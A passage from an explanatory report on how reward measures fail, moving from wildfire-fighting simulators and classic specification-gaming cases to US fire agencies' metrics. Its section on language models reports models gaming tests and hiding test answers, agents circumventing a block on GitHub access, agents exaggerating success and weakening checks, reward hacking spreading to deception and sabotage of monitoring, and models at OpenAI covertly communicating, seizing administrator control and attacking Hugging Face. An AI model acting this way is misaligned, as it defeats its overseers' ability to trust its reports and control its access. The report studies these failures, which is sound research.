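| Shared burning | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local count of treated cells | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The changed rules make ground crews carry and refill their water. They also let a fireline, a strip cleared to bare soil, start from burnt ground as well as from the map's edge or another fireline. Under both sets of rules, the difference reward beat the other two in all eight comparisons between teams trained with the same random seed, but the size of the gain varied. Under the main rules, individual teams scored between 17.4% and 25.3% with the difference reward and between 26.1% and 27.2% with the shared one.

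Training directly on the evaluation measure therefore gave the worst result of the three. The shared reward is a valid objective, but it gives an agent little information about the effect of its own actions. If a crew saves a cell just as the fire spreads elsewhere, it gets a worse reward after a useful action. An idle aircraft gets a good reward if the other seven agents do well. These effects average out with enough experience, but each team had only about three million agent steps.

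Under an earlier version of the rules, Moghaddasi measured the effect of chance by giving the two versions of a step separate random draws. This made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. About 47% of the rewards were negative, although a treatment in FLARE cannot increase burning.

The difference reward removes this noise without changing which treatment is best at that moment. It subtracts what the team would have received without the agent's treatment, and that amount is the same whichever treatment the agent chose. If another treatment would raise the team's reward for that step by three points, it would also raise the agent's difference reward by three. The two rewards therefore rank the agent's treatments in the same order, as long as everyone's positions and the other agents' treatments stay fixed.

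The local count has no such guarantee. It rewards two crews for wetting the same cell, and it rewards work near the fire that saves nothing. It still beat the shared reward in all eight comparisons, probably because working near the fire usually helps and the count rewards each agent for its own work. The experiment does not show whether a more skilled team would start to exploit the count.

Moghaddasi also tried a learned estimate of each agent's contribution, which would be useful when a simulator cannot replay a moment. Teams trained this way scored 27.0%, slightly worse than teams trained with the shared reward, although half of them had stopped learning by the end of training.

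In four of the teams that were still learning, the estimates predicted the team's total reward well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variation. But they made the effects of individual actions 9 to 42 times too large, depending on how many replays Moghaddasi used to check them. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. An estimate can probably predict the total from the size of the fire alone, without capturing what one crew adds. This is another case of a strong correlation despite errors in the comparisons an agent has to make.

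### Where the difference reward could still fail

The replay covers only one step, so it misses benefits that arrive later. A fireline cut well ahead of the fire prevents no burning in the step when a crew cuts it, so its difference reward is zero even if it stops the fire twenty steps later. In the worked example, plan B's firebreak would earn nothing when the crews cut it, although it saves the village.

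The one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance as an illustration fits this. The ground crews trained on the difference reward mostly sprayed water directly on the fire, which went out at step 69 with a burn score of 4.0%. With the shared reward, the fire was still spreading at step 100, with a score of about 18%. But a reward that favours direct attack may do worse on fires that crews can stop only from a distance. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps instead of one, so that the reward credits a fireline for the spread it later blocks.

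The difference reward also stops when the fire goes out. Suppose a crew puts out one burning cell per step and earns one unit for each. The crew earns ten units if the fire ends after ten steps, but can earn 100 if it burns for 100 steps, or about 63 with FLARE's discount factor of 0.99. The reward ranks the treatments correctly within a step, but its total over an episode can still be higher for a longer fire.

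The results show no sign of this problem, since the burn score fell in every comparison. This may be because one agent cannot easily keep a fire going. If it holds back, it loses reward immediately, and the other seven agents may put the fire out anyway. An agent that controlled the whole team would not face this obstacle.

### Clearing the forest for free

FLARE's burn score also leaves out the damage that firefighting does to the forest. When a crew or bulldozer cuts a fireline, the simulator removes all the fuel from the treated cells. The score counts only burning, so clearing a cell carries no penalty, and the difference reward can never be negative. The same counting choice would let an agent fell all 100 trees in the worked example.

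The rules limit how far a team could exploit this. A hand crew can clear one cell per step and a bulldozer up to three. Over 100 steps, four crews and two bulldozers could clear at most 1,000 of the 4,096 cells, or about a quarter of the map. In the main version, each new line must also start from the map's edge or an existing line. Murray and colleagues set a much tighter limit of 5%.

Agents are probably less likely to exploit the loophole under the difference reward, because clearing is rewarded only if it prevents burning in the same step. Under the shared reward, clearing can increase the reward many steps later, so a team that planned far enough ahead would have more reason to clear land. But the burn score would be the same whether a team saved a stand of trees or bulldozed it. A second measure that counted cleared cells could distinguish the two.

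### When doing nothing scores best

Hyun and colleagues used a fuller damage score, the one on which the worked example is based. The score includes civilians only in the full task, and covers just trees and agents in the fire-suppression tasks. They compared four ways of organising teams of agents, all using the 2024 language model GPT-4o, with a team that did nothing.

| Task | Agents | Damage if nobody acts | Damage with the four teams |
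|---|---|---|---|
| Put out a fire with water | 8 | 520 | 593 to 636 |
| Contain a fire without water | 6 | 661 | 737 to 757 |
| Find a fire and suppress it | 8 | 1,063 | 1,063 for all four |
| Find a fire, fly crews in and suppress it | 14 | 730 | 730 for all four |
| Full task with civilians | 15 | 5,503 | 5,516 to 5,572 |

In the first two tasks, doing nothing beat all four teams. In the next two, every team scored exactly the same as doing nothing, so the teams apparently had no effect on the fire.

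Each result averages only three maps, and the scores vary widely between maps. In the first task, the damage from doing nothing has a standard deviation of 175 points, more than any team's gap. That spread may make the comparison look weaker than it is, because some maps have worse fires and every team presumably faced the same three. Comparing the teams map by map would remove this variation, but three maps would still be a very small sample.

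Hyun and colleagues attribute the poor scores to lost agents, and the size of the gaps is consistent with this. In the first task, the teams scored 74 to 117 points worse than if nobody had acted. At 20 points per lost agent, that equals the penalty for losing about four to six of the eight firefighters. In the second task, the gap of 76 to 97 points equals the penalty for losing about four or five of the six agents. Losses of that size would mean the teams saved no trees overall, and if they did save some, they must have lost even more agents.

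Felled trees are another possible explanation, especially in the second task, where the team has no water and must clear firebreaks. The paper's scoring formula counts "Trees Destroyed", which could include trees that crews cut down, but a later passage describes a penalty for every tree burned, which would exclude them. If felled trees count, an unfinished firebreak adds damage without saving anything, so a team could score lower than if it had done nothing, even without losing anyone.

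The teams did badly on the damage score, but nobody had trained them on it, so these results are not an example of reward hacking. The teams repeatedly sent several agents to cut the same tree or stuck to old plans after the fire had crossed their firebreak. Some agents died this way. More capable models might do much better.

The results do show how a learning agent might respond to this score. An unskilled agent that sends its crews to the fire loses 20 points for each one that dies and may save nothing in return. Keeping them away could reduce its losses and would be the right choice for an agent with so little skill. But the agent could then get stuck, because it cannot learn to fight fires if its crews never approach one. The designer would see few deaths and might not notice that the agent was contributing nothing.

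Hyun and colleagues also convert the damage into a score between 0 and 1, which hides how the teams compare with doing nothing. A score of 0 corresponds to the damage from doing nothing plus the penalty for losing the agents. In the task where the team flies crews in, 730 points of damage therefore scores 0.28, even though doing nothing leads to the same damage. In the full task, the worst of the four teams, with 5,572 points, still scores 0.04. A reader who saw only these scores might think the teams had helped a little.

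The full task should show how well a team weighs trees against lives, but Hyun and colleagues left this skill out of their results because no team ever reached a situation with both an active fire front and civilians in danger. The weight of 100 points per civilian was therefore not really tested there. The size of the map also affects how much a death counts in the total. When average damage is about 5,500 points, one civilian's death changes the total by less than 2%. The standard deviation between maps is about 3,300 points, equivalent to 33 civilian deaths, so anyone comparing teams by the total alone could easily miss a difference in how many people died.

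### Rewards for water drops

The aerial task in *HIVEX* rewards firefighting actions more directly. Three planes collect water from around an island and drop it on burning trees or on trees in the fire's path. They earn rewards for putting out trees, wetting trees and collecting water, and another when the fire ends. They receive a penalty when fire comes within 150 units of the village centre. The reward function has no term for the number of trees that burn.

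The planes get a bonus when the fire ends, whether or not they helped, so the bonus is a poor signal of success. If every fire goes out within the episode, every policy gets the bonus, and it can affect training only through its timing.

The reward for reaching water is less clear. The task description sets it at 100 points, but a diagram in the same paper labels it small. *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, a later paper that shares an author with *HIVEX*, gives one point for collecting water. A one-point reward gives a plane more reason to aim its water. A burning tree is worth at most five points, so if each trip to the water were worth 100, the plane could earn more by ferrying water than by aiming it.

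The later paper made the reward much narrower. It kept the same simulator but changed the weights to focus on putting out trees.

| Reward term | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tree put out, at most | 5 | 1,000 |
| Tree wetted in advance, at most | 1 | 0.1 |
| Water collected | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole fire out | 10 | 0 |
| Fire too close to the village | −50 | 0 |

Under the new weights, the village has no effect on the reward. Putting out a burning tree is now worth 10,000 times as much as wetting a tree in advance, up from five times as much. The agent therefore has almost no reason to stop a fire from spreading, and its incentive to wait until more trees are burning is 200 times stronger per tree.

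*LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* tested whether instructions from a language model could help the planes learn. During training, the model sometimes took over a plane for up to 300 steps and sent it to a chosen place. In one version, the model followed a simple rule and sent planes to their nearest fire. In another, a language model first wrote a strategy in ordinary words.

One of the two language models tested earned an average reward per episode of 238 without help, 372 with the written strategies and 438 with the simple rule. Its reported reward for putting out burning trees rose in the same order, from 1.2 to 5.9 to 13.8. The tree rewards must be on a different scale from the weights, since a single tree could be worth up to 1,000 points.

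The instructions helped the planes earn more of the new reward. But the reward no longer measures the damage, so these figures cannot show whether the village was safer or more of the forest survived. A plane that puts out more burning trees may be better at finding fires early, or there may just be more trees on fire.

There is no evidence that the planes learned to wait for larger fires. They trained for 300,000 steps, the equivalent of only 100 full-length episodes, and without help they put out few burning trees. They may not have been skilled enough for waiting to increase their reward. The paper gives reward hacking as one reason people might want to steer agents during training. Testing for it here would require training the planes for longer and measuring burnt trees and fires near the village as well as the reward.

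The watchtower task in *HIVEX* has a related problem. Nine agents divide firefighting resources among nine towers, and an agent earns the most when its tower is well supplied and a fire is approaching. The reward counts preparation for a fire but not what burns. If the agents could also influence the fire, they would earn more by letting it approach a well-supplied tower.

### A task named after the tree count

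The published task that comes closest to rewarding a tree count, "Maximizing Collective Tree Count" in *HIVEX*, is about planting trees. Three drones collect seeds from a station, look for fertile ground near existing trees, drop the seeds and return before their batteries run out.

Despite its name, the task scores each seed by where it lands rather than giving a fixed reward per tree. A drone receives 0 to 20 points for the quality of the location and 0 to 10 for the seed's distance from other seeds and trees, so a seed on poor ground can earn nothing. If every seed earned the same reward, a drone could score well by dropping each one beside the station and going straight back for another.

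On steeper land with fewer trees, the drones' total reward fell, but they returned to the station about as often as before. *HIVEX* concludes that they were still dropping seeds at a steady rate but struggling to find good places for them. A count of dropped seeds would not have shown the decline.

The reward favours distant sites over equally good nearer ones, even though the nearer ones would save battery power. After dropping a seed, a drone earns a bonus for each 2.5 metres it flies back towards the station, scaled by the quality of the site. It can earn this bonus 20 times for a seed dropped 50 metres away, but only four times for one dropped ten metres away. The drone also receives its points for a seed when the seed lands, so the reward does not depend on whether a tree ever grows there.

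### Fires that are worth leaving alone

Most of these simulators follow a single fire and treat everything that burns as a loss. An agent that did perfectly on FLARE's burn score would put out every fire as fast as possible. This makes sense for a fire near a village, but some fires clear fuel that could feed a worse one later. A simulation that ends after 100 steps cannot include that benefit.

McGregor and colleagues could include it because their simulation covers a century of lightning fires. Their policy for timber companies let most fires burn, so it would count as a failure under a burn score, even though it was the best policy found for the timber companies' reward.

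## Case reports of agents that exploited hand-written rewards

In three well-known cases of reward hacking, involving a bicycle, a boat and a toy block, a reward that looked sensible led to behaviour that nobody wanted. A designer who bases a reward on the number of preserved trees could easily make the same mistake.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent that keeps falling over almost never reaches the goal by chance, so a reward for arriving would teach it very little. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

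Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it rides closer to a goal one kilometre away. If it rides in a circle with a 50-metre radius, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. Ten laps earn about as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

In the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which quote the bicycle paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move between positions loses one point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The designer then adds three points for each move forward, as a shaping reward meant to help the agent learn. A move forward now earns two points and a move back loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can keep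 gaining points this way forever.

Whether the agent finishes depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the agent finishes. At 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 points and finishing about 106, so a designer who raised the discount factor this far to make the agent more patient would stop it from finishing.

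The fix in Klassen's slides is to subtract three points for each move backwards. Moving forward and back then loses two points, as it did before the designer added shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping rewards of this kind do not change which policies are best, as a later section explains.

The matching mistake with trees is the running total of extinguished trees, described earlier, in a forest where trees can catch fire again.

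### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

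The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat hits them, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit them just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than any boat can by completing the course normally. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it raced better than people do.

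The score works well enough for human players because they also want to win the race. The agent had no reason to finish apart from the score, so hitting targets replaced winning as its goal. The wildfire planes' revised reward, which ignored the village, also replaced the goal with a subgoal.

OpenAI suggested several remedies but did not report testing any of them. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its races, or it could learn from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

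Simpler changes also have problems. If each target counted only once, the boat could hit them all and stop before the finish line. A large bonus for finishing would get the boat across the line, but without discounting, finishing sooner would not increase the reward. The boat could circle in the lagoon until just enough time remained to complete the course, and collect both rewards.

### A block turned upside down

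*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's underside while the arm was not touching the block, presumably to stop the arm from just holding the block in the air. The arm turned the red block over, which raised its underside without any stacking.

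If both blocks are three centimetres tall, the red block's underside is three centimetres above the table whether the block is stacked on the blue one or upside down on the table. The reward is the same in both positions, and turning a block over is easier than stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a fuller reward that would also require the red block's top to be above its underside and its underside to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

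This repair is weaker than the one for the bicycle. Subtracting points for the bicycle's backward moves makes the extra rewards cancel out on any round trip, so the designer doesn't need to guess which route the agent will take. But each condition on the block excludes only the wrong methods somebody has thought of. A limit on felling has the same weakness, since it stops the agent from clearing the forest but not from using other tricks.

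### How researchers collected the examples

Krakovna and colleagues keep a list of examples of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By April 2020 it contained about 60 examples, gathered from earlier lists and other researchers. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which discusses an earlier version of the list, credits the writer Gwern with collecting many of them. The sources range from conference papers to a bug report about a simulated arm that moved the table instead of sliding a block across it.

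Some agents exploited faults in the simulator rather than in the reward. One simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The discussion of *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes an agent that practised in an imperfect model of a video game and learned to move in ways that meant the monsters never shot fireballs. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because a designer can make wrong assumptions about the real world. For example, someone who writes a reward for managing traffic may assume that the road-control software has no security flaws.

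The list also includes cases with learned rewards. In one experiment, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

First-hand reports are important because stories about AI change in the retelling. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces a popular tale about army researchers who trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The decade, country and weather vary between versions. The tale probably began in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk whether a network was just responding to brightness. Similar failures do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, reported that his project photographed insects one species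 group at a time, and its program learned to identify them by the bubbles in the preserving alcohol.

Accounts of even well-documented cases can differ slightly. Krakovna and colleagues say that the boat received a shaping reward for hitting targets, whereas OpenAI describes the reward as the game's ordinary score. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because a designer could remove a shaping reward and keep the original one, but without the game's score the boat would have nothing to learn from.

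The list proves that agents exploit rewards and shows how they do it, but it can't show how often. People submit an example when an agent does something surprising, not when it behaves as intended. Sixty examples could come from a few hundred trained agents or from a hundred thousand. The list also received new submissions after it attracted attention, so its growth partly reflects publicity. Karwowski and colleagues add that most examples show that an agent found an exploit at some point in training, but not how its behaviour changed as optimisation increased. Their experiments, described earlier, were meant to measure this.

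The examples are probably also skewed towards failures that are easy to see. Anyone watching a burning boat go round a lagoon can see that something is wrong. An agent that chose plan C in the worked example would save 70 trees out of 100 and lose one villager. Without a better plan for comparison, the agent might look competent but unlucky, and nobody would report it.

Some cases are also hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from exploits such as the overturned block to useful solutions such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and helped it win. They say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds. If the designer had only wanted the block's underside off the table, turning it over would have been a good solution.

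### Language models and the tests that check their code

Many recent cases involve language models that write computer programs. Developers often grade these programs with unit tests, which run a program and check whether it gives the expected answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for working correctly, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. It might write a program that contains the expected answers, or change the tests so that every program passes. A fire agent could similarly learn which plots the survey aircraft photographs and protect only those.

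*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews many such reports. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and like DeepMind's list, its selection of incidents is biased towards failures. But several of the reports include rates as well as anecdotes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave a model the same task with different instructions and reported in June 2025 that telling it not to cheat made little difference.

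| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit about 20 attempts per instruction. If so, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three attempts, which is weak evidence that asking for the intended methods made cheating worse. The table better supports the conclusion that none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

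Later models behaved similarly on some tests. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. Cursor, which makes programming software, used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

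Whether retrieving a solution is a failure depends on what the test is for. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug has done the job well, but a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can also fix bugs that nobody has fixed before. In Cursor's review, only 37% of successes were evidence of that skill, although the model might have solved some of the others without looking up the answer.

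This problem can make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden code that described the expected answer. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

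Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks properly, cheats successfully on 25 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator excludes the 25 tasks where it cheated. A time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so this choice can change it greatly. None of the three figures shows how the model would have done on those 25 tasks if it had tried to solve them properly.

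Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides evidence that was unavailable for the boat and the bicycle. Rogero quotes a benchmark by Thaman in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such reasoning can help distinguish an agent that exploits its reward from one that has merely learned badly, which was impossible for the drones that left trees burning. But the reasoning isn't always available, and it may not accurately explain why the model acted.

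### When training rewards the cheating

If a model cheats successfully during training, its reward goes up and training makes the cheating more likely. Rogero reports some direct evidence of this from Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops language models. The team blocked certain actions that gave its coding agents access to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, including solutions to some test problems. The agents then tried to get around the block with other commands.

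OpenAI and Apollo Research studied the same process in OpenAI's model o3. They gave it information about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then looked at what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training went on.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Older cases, such as the bicycle agent that learned to ride in circles, did not reveal this risk because those agents had no other tasks to which the habit could spread.

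The developers had more success with a different repair called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying. According to Rogero, researchers have a limited understanding of why the method works, and it has known gaps. It leaves the faulty tests in place but is meant to limit what else the model learns from them.

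The most serious case in Rogero's review happened at OpenAI in 2026. For over two months, its models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July, then removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

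The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but the strongest models now can. If a tree-counting agent as capable as the strongest models could access the computer that stores the count, it might change the number directly instead of saving or even planting trees.

### Tests that reject correct work

A hand-written grader can also penalize good work. A unit test might fail a working program because its error message doesn't match exact wording that the task description never mentioned. FLARE's difference reward has a similar fault, since it gives crews no credit for firelines that help later.

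Rejecting correct work can make cheating more attractive. Suppose that a model's honest programs are correct 60% of the time, and that an exploit passes the tests 50% of the time. If the tests accept every correct program, honest work earns more reward. If they reject a third of the correct programs, honest work passes only 40% of the time, and training favours the exploit even though it works no better than before. Making tests stricter to prevent cheating could therefore encourage it, if the stricter tests also rejected more correct programs.

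### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among the Claude models. On SpecBench, another benchmark, more capable models showed less reward hacking.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that a more capable model is better at cheating but needs to do it less often. For example, a weak model might solve 40% of the tasks honestly and try exploits on the rest, succeeding a third of the time, so it cheats successfully on 20% of all tasks. A stronger model that solves 80% honestly and whose exploits always work also cheats successfully on 20%. On a harder test, where the stronger model could solve only 40% honestly, it would cheat successfully on 60%.

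Thaman found that some models that did not reward hack on standard tasks did so on harder versions, which fits this explanation. The earlier analysis of crew hours also fits, since the harmful choices came once the easy gains had run out.

A model's ability to find exploits is also different from its tendency to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of exploits, and both then found about 35% of a new set when asked to look for them. When they weren't asked, one still used exploits in about 25% of the cases and the other in fewer than 5%.

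The rates above mostly come from tests that researchers built or chose to study cheating, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions between people and AI agents for cases where the agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. These sessions had no fixed grader to exploit, so the figure covers a wider kind of misconduct than reward hacking. But the sample included ordinary sessions as well as striking failures, which makes it possible to calculate a rate.

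## Forest and fire agencies that managed by counts

For decades, government agencies have directed fire crews by simple numbers, such as the share of fires they stopped quickly or the acres they cleared of fuel. That is long enough for effects to appear that a 100-step simulation would miss.

An agency's record is harder to interpret than a trained agent's. Its thousands of staff care about budgets, careers, safety and the forest itself, so no single reward drives them all. Schultz, Thompson and McCaffrey (2019), in *Forest Service fire management and the elusiveness of change*, add that staff tend to fall back on their professional training and on what their organisation already knows how to do. The results of a decision may take decades to appear, and nobody can run the same forest twice under different rules. So even when an agency's numbers improve while its forests get worse, it is hard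 to tell how much managing by those numbers contributed to the decline.

### Every fire out by ten in the morning

In the 1930s, after several disastrous fire seasons, the US Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m. rule", which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the next day. The government expected this to save money, according to CEPR's *The Deadly Cost of Misguided Federal Wildfire Policy* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank that opposes such rules. The agency measured speed, while its goal was to limit fire damage. For any single fire the two usually go together, because a fire that goes out early burns little.

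A rule to save as many trees as possible in each fire can lead to greater losses over a series of fires. Many forests in the western United States evolved with frequent mild fires that burned brush and dead wood. Around Big Bear Lake in California, many forests once burned every five to ten years, but most of the nearby land has now gone more than a century without a fire. If crews put out every mild fire, fuel builds up, and later fires are more intense and harder to stop. Researchers call this the fire suppression paradox. It happened even though crews followed the rule, because the rule covered only the present fire.

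Official policy changed long ago. A 1995 federal review called for returning fire to the forests, and guidance from 2009 lets managers fight one side of a lightning fire while leaving another side to burn. But Schultz and colleagues report that crews still suppressed and rapidly contained about 98% of fires. The researchers think performance measures are part of the reason. One measure is the success rate of the initial attack, the first attempt to stop a new fire. Another is what share of the land burned by natural fires benefited from burning, which is hard to increase if crews stop nearly every fire quickly. In theory, a manager could claim credit for beneficial burning after trying hard to put the fire out.

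The Forest Service's manual defines success more broadly, as achieving reasonable objectives, exposing firefighters no more than necessary, and building public support. Schultz and colleagues found no performance measure for any of the three.

A success rate also gives every fire the same weight. *The fire suppression bias*, ecologist Mark Kreider's summary of his own research, reports that the Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres. The other 1% account for 98% of the burned area. An agency could therefore have a high success rate even in a year of severe fires.

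### Stopping the mild fires and missing the severe ones

Suppression can make the average fire more severe even if no extra fuel builds up. Suppose fires would burn 80 acres mildly and 20 severely if nobody fought them. Crews can stop most mild fires but few severe ones, so they save 72 of the mild acres and 4 of the severe ones. Only 24 acres burn, but 16 of them burn severely, which raises the severe share of burned acres from 20% to 67%.

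Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, called this the suppression bias and measured it in a simulation. They ran each fire with the same weather and fuel under five policies, from no suppression to the most that crews could achieve. Under one policy, which they called progressive suppression, crews let mild fires spread fairly freely and fought more intense ones harder. They simulated five million fires with varying fuel dryness and another five million with varying amounts of fuel.

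Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned severely was on average more than twice as high as with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 3, the same increase that 102 years of climate change would cause with no suppression. That comparison assumes high greenhouse-gas emissions, so slower warming would take longer to have the same effect.

Burned area also grew faster in percentage terms under maximum suppression.

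| Policy | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

A faster growth rate here doesn't mean that more area burned. An area that doubles from 100 acres to 200 is still much smaller than one that grows by half, from 1,000 acres to 1,500. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned. In their model, suppression can only slow or stop a fire, so it shouldn't add any severely burned acres either. The average fire becomes more severe mostly because suppression removes the mild ones.

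The model also treats every fire as independent of earlier ones, so it leaves out the suppression paradox. Kreider and colleagues say this may make their estimates conservative, since real forests would also accumulate extra fuel. The model shows that suppression makes the remaining fires more severe, but it doesn't show that a forest with suppression loses more in total. Its fires burn on a uniform slope with continuous fuel, unlike those in a real landscape. The pattern of fire sizes is more realistic. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of simulated fires caused 91% of the burned area, close to the 98% in the American record.

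### Suppression, climate and houses

Suppression is only one reason wildfires have become more destructive. In a 2024 report, the USDA Office of Inspector General, which audits the Forest Service, named suppression, overgrown forests, climate change and the growing number of homes near forests as causes.

A hotter, drier climate makes fuel burn more readily, and fire suppression leaves more fuel to burn. New houses put more people and property in a fire's path, even if they don't change how the forest burns. They also make it riskier to let a mild fire burn, which can lead to more suppression.

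*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* uses simulation, which can change one cause at a time, to study Mediterranean landscapes. When nobody fought the fires, more years of adverse weather increased the burned area by up to 64%. Strong active suppression reduced it by up to about 89%, with little difference between climates. Together, these changes would leave the burned area at about 18% of its original level, so effective suppression could more than offset that change in climate.

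Kreider and colleagues point out that nearly all real landscapes have had some fire suppression, so there are almost no landscapes without it for comparison. Protected areas, where crews suppress fires less, tend to have milder fires, as Kreider and colleagues' model predicts. But these areas may also differ in terrain, forest type and distance from towns. The evidence that suppression builds up fuel in forests adapted to frequent fire is strong, but nobody can say precisely how much of the damage from a particular fire is due to suppression, weather or housing.

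### The case for putting fires out early

A small fire is easier to stop than a large one, and crews often can't know which small fires would stay mild. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Fighting fire with flexibility* argues against suppressing every fire but accepts that fast suppression is critical in many situations, especially near communities. Kreider and colleagues warn that letting mild fires spread may be unsafe or impractical, and would probably expose people to light smoke more often.

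American policy has moved back towards suppressing every wildfire. In a letter obtained by ProPublica (2025), the chief of the Forest Service directed staff in 2025 to put fires out as quickly as possible. In April 2026, the Interior Department, which manages other federal land, called for "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire. The department has also begun combining its fire programmes into a new US Wildland Fire Service, while the Forest Service remains separate, under the Agriculture Department.

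The Wildland Fire Service defends the policy as a response to an unusually severe year, with a warm winter, little snow and dry fuel. Critics worry that it sends crews to remote fires that threaten nobody. Knox (2026), in *After firefighting deaths, advocates alarmed by ‘deepening wildfire crisis,’ agencies’ strategies*, reports that a fire on the Utah–Colorado border overtook a crew of five in June, killing four. A former firefighter asked how far the policy had influenced the crew's assignment. The agency replied that aggressive initial attack means sending more resources early, not asking individuals to take greater risks. As of late August, investigators had not published their full findings, so the deaths are not evidence that the policy was at fault.

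Full suppression may still be right in a particular year. A dry August with few crews available is a bad time to let a fire spread. But if agencies have a good reason to postpone burning every year, the fuel keeps accumulating.

### Counting the same acre six times

Crews can also remove fuel deliberately, by thinning trees, chipping or piling the cut wood, and burning under safe conditions. The goal is to make destructive fires less likely, and the Forest Service measures this work mainly by the number of acres treated.

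NBC News' *The Forest Service is overstating its wildfire prevention progress to Congress* (2022) traced the work on one 173-acre area near Big Bear Lake. Because the agency's database recorded each step separately, the same land added 744 acres to the totals.

| Step | Acres reported |
|---|---|
| Cut trees | 173 |
| Prune the remaining trees | 173 |
| Pile the cut wood | 173 |
| Chip some of the wood | 52 |
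| Burn some of the piles | 18 |
| Burn the other piles | 155 |
| Total | 744 |

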